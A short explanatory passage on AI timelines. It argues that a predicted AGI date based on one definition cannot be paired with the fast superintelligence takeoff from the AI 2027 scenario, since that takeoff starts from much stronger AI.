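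It is a mistake to take the date from one definition of AGI and the takeoff speed from another. Suppose someone predicts AGI at the start of 2028, meaning AI that can do most office work under supervision. A listener remembers that in *AI 2027*, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in little more than half a year, so he expects superintelligence in the second half of 2028. But the takeoff in that scenario starts from much stronger AI. If AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks doesn't arrive until the start of 2032, even a takeoff that fast would bring superintelligence four years later than he expects.
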